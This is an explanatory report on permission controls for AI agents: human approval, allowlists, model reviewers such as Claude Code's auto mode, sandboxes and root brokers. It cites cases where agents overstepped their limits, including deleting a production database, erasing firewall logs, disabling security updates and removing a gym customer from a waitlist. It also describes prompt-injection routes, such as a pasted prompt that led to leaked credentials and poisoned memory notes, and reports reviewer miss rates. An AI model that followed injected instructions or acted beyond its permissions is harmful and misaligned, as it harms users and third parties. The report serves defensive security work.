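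Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example in which the same request and command have different effects in two projects. A user asks an agent to remove a program's old build files and compile it again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in the project defines what "clean" does. In one project it deletes only the old build, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history, so nobody can tell from the command which will happen.

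An allowlist depends even more on the command's text, because software has to use that text to work out which program will run. Suwansathit and colleagues trace OpenClaw's many advisories on command policy to the assumption that parsing a command's text reveals what the command is. This assumption failed in several unrelated ways, so fixing one left the others open.

Even a correctly parsed list gives little protection if its rules are broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule permitting some shell commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

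Allowlists work better for programs with one narrow job, such as extracting the text of a PDF. The software that enforces an allowlist doesn't get tired as a person does, but it can't check whether an action suits the request, so a rule that lets the assistant move files also lets it move the wrong ones.

### How carefully people read prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as the prompts multiply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and the company's August 2026 post gives 97%.

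A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for routine commands. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

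In a more informative experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's model reviewer, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed.

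The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and it doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because it stayed the same throughout.

Experienced users seem to supervise differently. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Interrupting can work when an agent drifts off course slowly, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

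### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead decide once what the assistant may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

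One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
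| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate for these actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from the group with a model reviewer was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

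Most participants with rules had postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The second group shows that good detection isn't enough either. The model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

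Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as excess if the assigned task didn't require it, even if the participant was happy to allow it. One such action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 people in the rules group who saw that prompt approved it. The simulation took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random.

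Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and these descriptions may be easier to judge than a shell command. But Yan's participants also saw fewer prompts, and over a third of the actions were excessive, so they had more reason to pay attention. Neither study separates these explanations.

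Plain-language rules also need software that can identify which tools spend money or delete things. Yan built a prototype in which a model sorts tools by their descriptions, and tested it separately. When a simulated user forbade a category, the prototype failed to block 14% of the tools in that category. Yan doesn't consider the prototype reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### Binding an approval to an exact action

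Even a careful user can approve the wrong action if the assistant writes the approval prompt. A hijacked assistant could say an email is going to the accountant and leave out a second recipient. An approval that covers a whole session or tool can also authorise an action the user never saw.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions for an approval to count as independent protection. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. They examined ten systems for running agents and could measure in eight of them whether the action could change after approval. In four of those eight, it could.

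Their own system, Agent Step-Up, works in four steps:

1. A gateway on a separate machine converts the tool call into a standard record of the action and its details.
2. The gateway writes the approval card from this record. The agent's own explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a digest of the record, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
4. The gateway executes the stored record once and nothing else.

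In scripted tests, the system stopped every attempt to swap the approved action for another or reuse an approval. Approvals without this binding allowed both every time. These results don't depend on how attentive the approver is.

The results on reading the card depend on how the approver uses it, and none of the approvers were people. Some were simple simulations of a person. When one of these compared the card with the task, misleading descriptions succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the card and 3% if the gateway wrote it. Other approvers were language models. Fifteen of these caught 30% of attacks without the trusted card and 98% with it, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

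Kodathala and colleagues say they have no data on human subjects and make no claim about how often people catch attacks. Their simulated approver compared every card with the user's request, which real users may not do. Flooding the simulated approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

Binding is most useful for actions such as emails and payments, where the tool call contains the recipient and the amount. For a shell command, an exact record may contain only "python3 tidy.py", so the operator knows which command will run but not what it will do.

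### A second model as the reviewer

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent can both have a second model review commands, but researchers have tested Claude Code's auto mode much more thoroughly. Anthropic introduced it as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and released it to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default on several subscription plans. Since version 2.1.283, sessions in the terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

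Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the reviewing model unless a narrow rule already permits them. Anthropic gives this model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the reviewer's decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans that content before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks hostile.

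This protects the reviewer but limits the information it receives. If the agent wrote "tidy.py" earlier in the session, the reviewer can read the script in the tool call that created it. If the script came with a downloaded project, the reviewer normally sees only its name.

The review has two stages. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second pass, in which the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates for the preview, when the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6:

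| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the false denials but lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it rests on only 52 cases. Even if those were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

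An independent test produced a much worse figure. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 4 April, eleven days after the preview began. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, gives Claude Code requests that leave the target or scope of an action unclear. Auto mode missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains that this was partly because 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) were file edits that never reached the reviewer. Every unsafe edit among them therefore counted as a miss.

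The 17% figure comes from real incidents at Anthropic, while AmPermBench uses deliberately ambiguous requests and counts actions that the reviewer never saw. Neither figure is an error rate for everyday use. Anthropic leaves edits inside the project unreviewed because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control. That reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant that edits invoices in an ordinary downloads folder.

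Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then, so AmPermBench's figure may not describe the current version. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases. Auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic made improvements and 7% afterward. However, Wu and colleagues still described edits inside the project as exempt from review in October 2026.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to all sessions. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

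In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three recent Claude models running in Claude Code 2.1.205 (July 2026) with auto mode on. This result is weak evidence about the reviewer's effect, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The test provides stronger evidence for OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison (2026), who has long warned about injection, says he would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

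### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, gives the reviewer better information. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the proposed command in the container with the network off. Caper then gives a reviewing model a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

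The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 programming tasks in which an agent can easily cause a particular harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks also has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden code | Harmless twins blocked |
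|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because both used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. With those models, the auto mode row doesn't measure the version that Anthropic's customers use, but it does suggest that auto mode, as designed, misses harm inside a script it can't read.

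Making the reviewer stricter wouldn't solve this. When Caper's reviewer read the whole conversation without the report, harm from hidden code fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless cases. With the report, it could distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one in most pairs.

Caper has drawbacks too. On SABER, the share of tasks that agents completed safely fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with Caper. The report also covers only one run, and a program may behave differently next time. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about Caper and tried to deceive it.

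Caper improves on reviewing text, but it can't replace isolation because it relies on a sandbox to show what a command does. If the command ran on the host instead, the damage would be done before the reviewer saw the report. Caper also can't test sending an email this way, because nobody can recall a sent message.

### Useful checks or false assurance?

Developers who defend these controls mostly present them as protection against honest mistakes. Nous Research sees its own prompts and command filters this way, and Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch mistakes and overeager actions. Anthropic recommends the mode to people who would otherwise skip approval altogether, and says it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical systems.

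*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that a model can't take over the person's role. A request often leaves out facts that only the user knows, and no reviewer can infer them reliably. A reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewer too.

They support this with an April 2026 survey of 21 commercial and open-source agents. Fifteen asked people to approve actions, and none relied on a model alone to decide what was safe. Anthropic's change of default in August weakens that evidence, though it doesn't refute the argument about missing information. Wang and colleagues also concede that approval currently works badly and turns users into "OK-button machines".

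Operators have few good alternatives. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers they can't inspect or control. They also reviewed 21 designs, mostly from researchers, and none fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

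An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why some people think these checks give false assurance. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that looked like ordinary task instructions. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections hold in such a case, because the instruction came from the user and a check against the user's intentions would not flag it. The exercise predates auto mode, which now has a rule against approving the transfer of secrets to outside services. That rule might stop a similar attempt, but Anthropic has not reported repeating the exercise.

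The two sides agree on most of the facts, and in practice a reviewer's value depends on what it replaces. Adding one to an assistant that would otherwise run unchecked probably prevents some harm. Turning off a sandbox because a reviewer seems good enough is a poor choice, since any action the reviewer misses can then affect the whole account.

### Which failures each control catches

| Failure | Person | Allowlist | Model reviewer | Sandbox |
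|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command that is plainly dangerous | Sometimes, and less often after many prompts | If no rule permits it | Usually | If the harm lies outside the boundary |
| Harm hidden in a script | Rarely | Not if the list permits the script | Rarely, unless it sees the effects | If the harm lies outside the boundary |
| An action the user didn't want | If the prompt describes it clearly | Only if no rule permits it | Often, but it can misread consent | Not if the assistant has access |
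| A hijacked assistant emailing a stranger | If the prompt shows the true recipient | Only with a rule about recipients | Often, but attackers can retry | Not if the mail tool allows it |

Of the four controls, only the sandbox works without anyone needing to understand the command. The other three are most useful for actions that the sandbox allows.

### Why a sandbox needs fewer prompts

Without a sandbox, cautious software has to ask the user to approve any command whose effect it can't predict, which includes almost every script. If the script runs in a sandbox, the software can skip that prompt because the operating system will block anything beyond the sandbox's boundary. It needs to ask only when the assistant needs access beyond that boundary, for example to contact a new website.

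Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. The sandbox allows writing only inside the workspace and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own testing, but this figure doesn't measure prevented damage. Users might also give each prompt more attention when there are fewer, as the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests, but that experiment didn't include a sandbox.

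For the invoice request, the assistant could run "tidy.py" in a sandbox without asking, as long as the script works on a copy of the downloads folder or the operator has a backup. The operator would then see only one prompt, showing the accountant's address and the list of attachments, before the assistant sends the email.

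## Which design suits which deployment?

The choice between trusting the message channel and confining the tools depends mostly on what the host holds, who can message the assistant and whose text it reads. These five deployments differ on all three.

| Deployment | Likely serious failure | Boundary that limits it | Usefulness given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, spare machine with separate accounts | A hostile document misuses the assistant's own accounts | The machine and its accounts | The operator has to forward mail and files |
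| One person, main laptop | A hijack or mistake reaches private files and signed-in websites | A sandbox with a few shared folders | Control of the laptop's programs and browser |
| Family or group chat | One member obtains another's private data | A separate assistant that holds only shared data | Help that depends on private mail or calendars |
| Company team | A colleague or outside document misuses shared credentials | One gateway and set of accounts per team | Requests that cross teams |
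| Server administration | A wrong command destroys live data | A separate program that holds the root rights | Improvised repairs |

### Official advice and its evidence

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and advises against running it on a standard personal or company workstation. For organisations that want to try it, Microsoft recommends using a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, giving OpenClaw its own non-privileged credentials and access only to non-sensitive data, and reinstalling it regularly. Microsoft also says that for most environments the right decision may be not to deploy it.

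Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is more doubtful about virtual machines than Microsoft is. Its *Case Study* (2026) warns that a basic container or virtual machine may not isolate the assistant well enough without further safeguards. The reason it gives is that the kernel is shared with the host, which is true of containers but not of virtual machines. In practice the two positions are close, because Microsoft also recommends IMDA's further safeguards, which are network limits, separate identities and logging.

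The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) give the strictest advice on which tasks to give agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. Taken literally, this rules out an assistant that reads its owner's mailbox. But the agencies also describe controls for privileged actions and deletions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, and asks users to take that risk deliberately rather than through defaults they overlooked.

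The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends secure sandboxes for higher-risk uses, according to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, whereas Microsoft would isolate OpenClaw whatever the task. The NCSC published this interim advice on 20 August 2026 and is still working on formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

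Standards bodies have published less specifically on agents. In May, the NCSC referred organisations to ETSI EN 304 223, a European AI security standard, and drew on it to advise giving agents the least access for the shortest time (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans "overlays", sets of security controls tailored to particular uses, for single agents and groups of agents (NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*). In early 2026, NIST was collecting comments on an outline for a different use, predictive AI.

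Little of this advice cites measurements. Microsoft bases its case on public reports and an attack it calls plausible, in which a malicious skill (an add-on containing instructions and often code) steals tokens and changes the assistant's settings. The Five Eyes agencies illustrate their points with invented scenarios. They say gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

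IMDA also cites over 400 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April 2026, and scans by the firm Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Such counts depend heavily on the scanner. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study that used three scanners on 67,453 submitted skills. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one.

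These figures show that OpenClaw has been risky to run, but they don't show how much a virtual machine or a separate account reduces the harm. Jing's tests with the sandbox on and off are better evidence of that. DIGIT reports that the NCSC expects effective practice to change as the evidence develops.

### One person, on a spare machine or a laptop

OpenClaw's default of running tools directly on the host is easiest to justify on a spare machine with its own accounts. If malicious instructions in an invoice hijack the assistant there, the attacker gains little beyond what the operator has forwarded to the assistant, so a sandbox inside the machine would add little protection.

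TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates a Mac mini or Raspberry Pi as only medium isolation, below a virtual machine or container, because it is a real machine with real credentials. This objection is much weaker if the credentials belong only to the assistant. The machine may still be able to reach the family's other computers, so the operator should put it on a guest network.

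The operator also needs a backup from which to rebuild the machine. Microsoft notes that a copy of OpenClaw's workspace contains no credentials, while a copy of its whole settings folder includes them. Restoring even the workspace copy can bring back an attack if the assistant's notes contain planted instructions. In an example from IMDA, one note contains an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another contains an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they cause the assistant to leak the data when it next prepares a report. The operator should therefore keep several dated backups and read the notes in a backup before restoring it.

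On a main laptop, the same attack could reach years of mail and the accounts signed in on the browser. Someone without a second machine can run every assistant session in a sandbox and share only the folders a job needs. Running the whole assistant in a small virtual machine would also contain malicious plugins. In either case, the assistant can no longer operate the laptop's own programs or use the owner's existing website logins.

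Microsoft is also adding protection for agents that run on people's ordinary computers. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview of process isolation, which can run model-generated code inside a boundary that restricts its access to files and the network. This would limit damage from the assistant's commands, but if the gateway and its plugins stayed outside the boundary, they would still have the access that worried Microsoft in February.

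A managed assistant may suit people who don't want to configure privileges and isolation themselves. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* calls OpenClaw unsuitable for casual use and contrasts it with ChatGPT Agent, which refuses bank transfers and asks before sending email. Trend Micro sells security products, but the two assistants' defaults do differ. Zheng and colleagues offer non-technical users a skill that applies safer settings to OpenClaw. That could prevent common mistakes, but the people least able to inspect an add-on would have to trust another one.

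*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran mainly on the user's own machine and had enterprise-grade security. Laptop owners who want a local assistant therefore have to supply much of the protection themselves.

### Families and company teams

In a family chat, the most likely failure is that the assistant reveals private information without anyone attacking it. For example, a teenager asks what the parents are planning for a birthday, and the assistant searches a parent's mail and answers. Everyone who can message the assistant can use its permissions, so the safest group assistant can access only what the whole group may see, such as a shared calendar and a shopping list. It doesn't need a shell. However, it can't tell whether a parent is free on Thursday unless the parent copies their work appointments into the shared calendar.

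A parent who also wants a private assistant, separate from the family's, should run it on its own gateway. On a shared gateway, a sandbox keeps the family's agent from reading other agents' sessions by default, but according to OpenClaw it doesn't stop an agent outside the sandbox from reading the family's chats. Stricter settings may be enough for a family whose members trust each other, but not for a group chat that includes acquaintances.

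A company team has more valuable credentials and reads more text from strangers. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. In their scenario, an attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's, which delays detection.

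To limit this, the agencies recommend a distinct identity for each agent, narrow permissions, and human approval for high-impact actions. For OpenClaw, a company could give each team its own gateway in a virtual machine, with accounts created for the assistant. Sales and payroll shouldn't share a gateway, even if everyone in both teams is trustworthy, because malicious instructions in a document could hijack the sales assistant and expose salaries. With separate gateways, the sales assistant couldn't check whether payroll had paid a commission, so someone would have to ask payroll.

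A company can't protect an assistant it doesn't know about, and Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations deployed OpenClaw without their IT department's approval. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Sophos, which sells security products, accepts OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. That restriction would exclude most of the work a team wants from it.

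IMDA suggests testing the limits before relying on them. A tester can ask the assistant to open a file it shouldn't be able to access, or ask it to "clean up the folder" and check that it waits for approval before deleting anything. IMDA also warns that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart, so the company should store them elsewhere.

### When the job requires root

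A server-administration assistant might install security updates, restart a stalled web server and free space on a full disk. On most Linux servers, much of this work requires root. In an ordinary container, the assistant could update only the container's own software. If the container had enough access for the assistant to repair the host, the assistant could also destroy the host.

Hostile text can reach this assistant even if it never opens an email. Web servers log the page addresses and browser names that visitors send, so a stranger can put an instruction in the log that the assistant reads to diagnose a fault. The assistant can also do damage while pursuing a legitimate goal. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts.

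IMDA advises operators not to give OpenClaw root access. They can follow this advice and still automate much of the job if a narrower mechanism holds the root rights.

The simplest mechanism is sudo, which can let an account run only certain commands as root. The operator creates a separate account for the assistant, without the blanket sudo rights that cloud servers often give their default account. A rule could then permit only "systemctl restart nginx", which restarts the nginx web server. The assistant can read the logs, see that the server has stalled, and restart it, but can't use sudo for anything else.

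Such rules are easy to write too broadly. Many text editors can open a shell, so permission to run one as root amounts to full root access. Permission to run a maintenance script as root is just as broad if the assistant can change the script. Permission to install any package gives root to whoever wrote the package, because its installation scripts run as root. The safety of the restart rule also depends on the assistant's other permissions. Nginx starts as root and can load extra modules listed in its configuration, so an assistant that can also edit the configuration can run its own code as root.

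A broker gives the operator finer control. It is a small program that holds the root rights and accepts requests for a few named operations. A security update could work as follows:

1. The assistant asks the broker to install security updates on a named server. It doesn't send a shell command.
2. The broker checks that its rules permit the operation on that server, that no other update is running and that a recent snapshot of the disk exists.
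3. If the operation needs approval, the broker asks a person through a channel that the assistant can't use to answer.
4. The broker builds the command from a fixed template, runs it as root and records the result on another machine.
5. The assistant receives the output and decides what to request next.

A broker would have the same flaw as Hardy's compiler if its "delete old logs" operation accepted any file path, because a hijacked assistant could supply the path to the customer database. The broker should select the old logs itself. It should also limit how often the assistant can repeat an operation, because constantly restarting a website would keep it offline.

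The logs need protection from the assistant too. In another scenario from the Five Eyes agencies, an employee asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because it has broad write access. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review every request to delete them. IMDA applies the same reasoning to network limits and kill switches. If an assistant has full root, these controls have to be on another machine or with the cloud provider, because root can change anything on the server.

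Some repairs don't match any operation the broker offers. For privileged actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues when a job needs them. For such a repair, the operator might approve a certificate that lets the assistant log in to one server as root for ten minutes, after which a stolen copy would be useless.

A login certificate that expires after ten minutes still leaves time for damage. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and a hijacked assistant could use the ten minutes to create another root account that never expires. The certificate is safer if it also restricts the login to one command. If the repair needs an open shell, a person should watch the session and check afterwards for new accounts, login keys and scheduled jobs.

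The assistant can experiment more freely on a staging copy, which is a duplicate of the server. It can have full root there because the operator can delete and recreate the copy. The assistant tries the update, fixes what breaks and writes the successful steps into a script. A person reviews the script and runs it on the live server, where the assistant has no account. The copy shouldn't contain live passwords or customer data, or be able to connect to live systems. Tests on the copy can still miss problems. A change that takes a second on a small test database might lock the real one for an hour, and a malicious script can check which server it is on before doing any harm.

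Rollback limits the damage from mistakes that other safeguards miss. Before each change, the operator takes a snapshot that the assistant can't delete, and restores it if something breaks. An online shop also needs a continuous record of database changes. After restoring the snapshot, the operator can replay that record up to the moment before the mistake, which recovers the orders customers placed in between.

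IMDA recommends rebuilding a cloud server from a clean image after a hijack, because a restart could leave the attacker's changes in place. The assistant's memory and connected services may need restoring too. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to make sure they can reverse agents' actions where necessary and halt agents during a task. It should be possible to halt an agent from outside the chat, since Summer Yue's messages failed to stop hers.

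These measures make the assistant slower and less able to improvise. An assistant with full root might repair an unfamiliar fault overnight, while one that depends on a broker may have to wake somebody. An operator who needs unattended repairs can give the assistant permanent root on a virtual machine that runs one service and holds no keys to other systems. An attacker could still destroy that service and steal its data, which may be acceptable for a hobby website but not for a hospital's patient records.

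### An illustrative expected-loss comparison

An operator can compare the cost of confinement with the losses it prevents. The figures below are illustrative and are not estimates of any real product's risk.

Suppose an assistant on a main laptop reads 20 outside items a day, and one in 1,000 is hostile. It then reads 7.3 hostile items a year. If each has a 1% chance of hijacking it, the operator can expect 0.073 hijacks a year, or about one every 14 years. Suppose also that a hijack costs $20,000 without confinement and $2,000 with it, and that confinement costs $500 a year in set-up and blocked tasks.

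expected saving = hostile items × success rate × (unconfined loss − confined loss)

= 7.3 × 0.01 × ($20,000 − $2,000) = $1,314 a year

Net of the $500, confinement saves the operator an average of $814 a year. The table shows how far each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before confinement no longer saved money.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile items a year | 7.3 | About 2.8 |
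| Success rate per item | 1% | About 0.38% |
| Loss without confinement | $20,000 | About $8,850 |
| Loss with confinement | $2,000 | About $13,150 |
| Yearly cost of confinement | $500 | $1,314 |

Smaller changes can reverse the answer when they are combined. Halving either the number of hostile items or the success rate leaves confinement worthwhile, but halving both reduces the saving to about $329.

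Published attack success rates fall on both sides of the break-even point. At the 0.2% that Gray Swan measured for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5, confinement saves only $263 a year, which is less than it costs. It would pay for itself at that rate if attackers sent this operator 14 or more hostile items a year. Zheng and colleagues cite tests on a live OpenClaw installation in which attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time, and 64% to 74% after the testers had tampered with the assistant's stored knowledge, identity or capabilities. At 24.6%, the saving would exceed $32,000 a year. But that rate comes from deliberate tests, and the calculation assumes almost two full losses a year, whereas most operators would change their set-up after the first.

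A spare machine may not need a second sandbox. If a hijack there would cost $3,000 and a sandbox would reduce that to $2,000, the expected saving is only $73 a year. A sandbox also saves little on a laptop if the operator gives the sandboxed assistant access to the most important accounts, because a hijack would then cost almost as much as it would without the sandbox.

The calculation treats a small chance of losing $20,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,460 a year. An operator who couldn't survive a $20,000 loss should be willing to pay more for confinement than the calculation suggests.

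This calculation also leaves out accidents. Suppose the assistant makes one serious mistake every ten years, which costs $5,000 without confinement and $2,000 with it. Confinement would then save another $300 a year on average. Even at a 0.2% success rate for attacks, the total saving would be about $563 a year, and confinement would again be worth its cost.

The calculation counts only the user's losses, so it omits harm to other people. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The assistant achieved what its user had asked for, so the user's calculated losses could be zero. A sandbox that allowed access to the gym's website wouldn't necessarily have prevented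 the harm, but a prompt that clearly showed the effect on the other customer might have.
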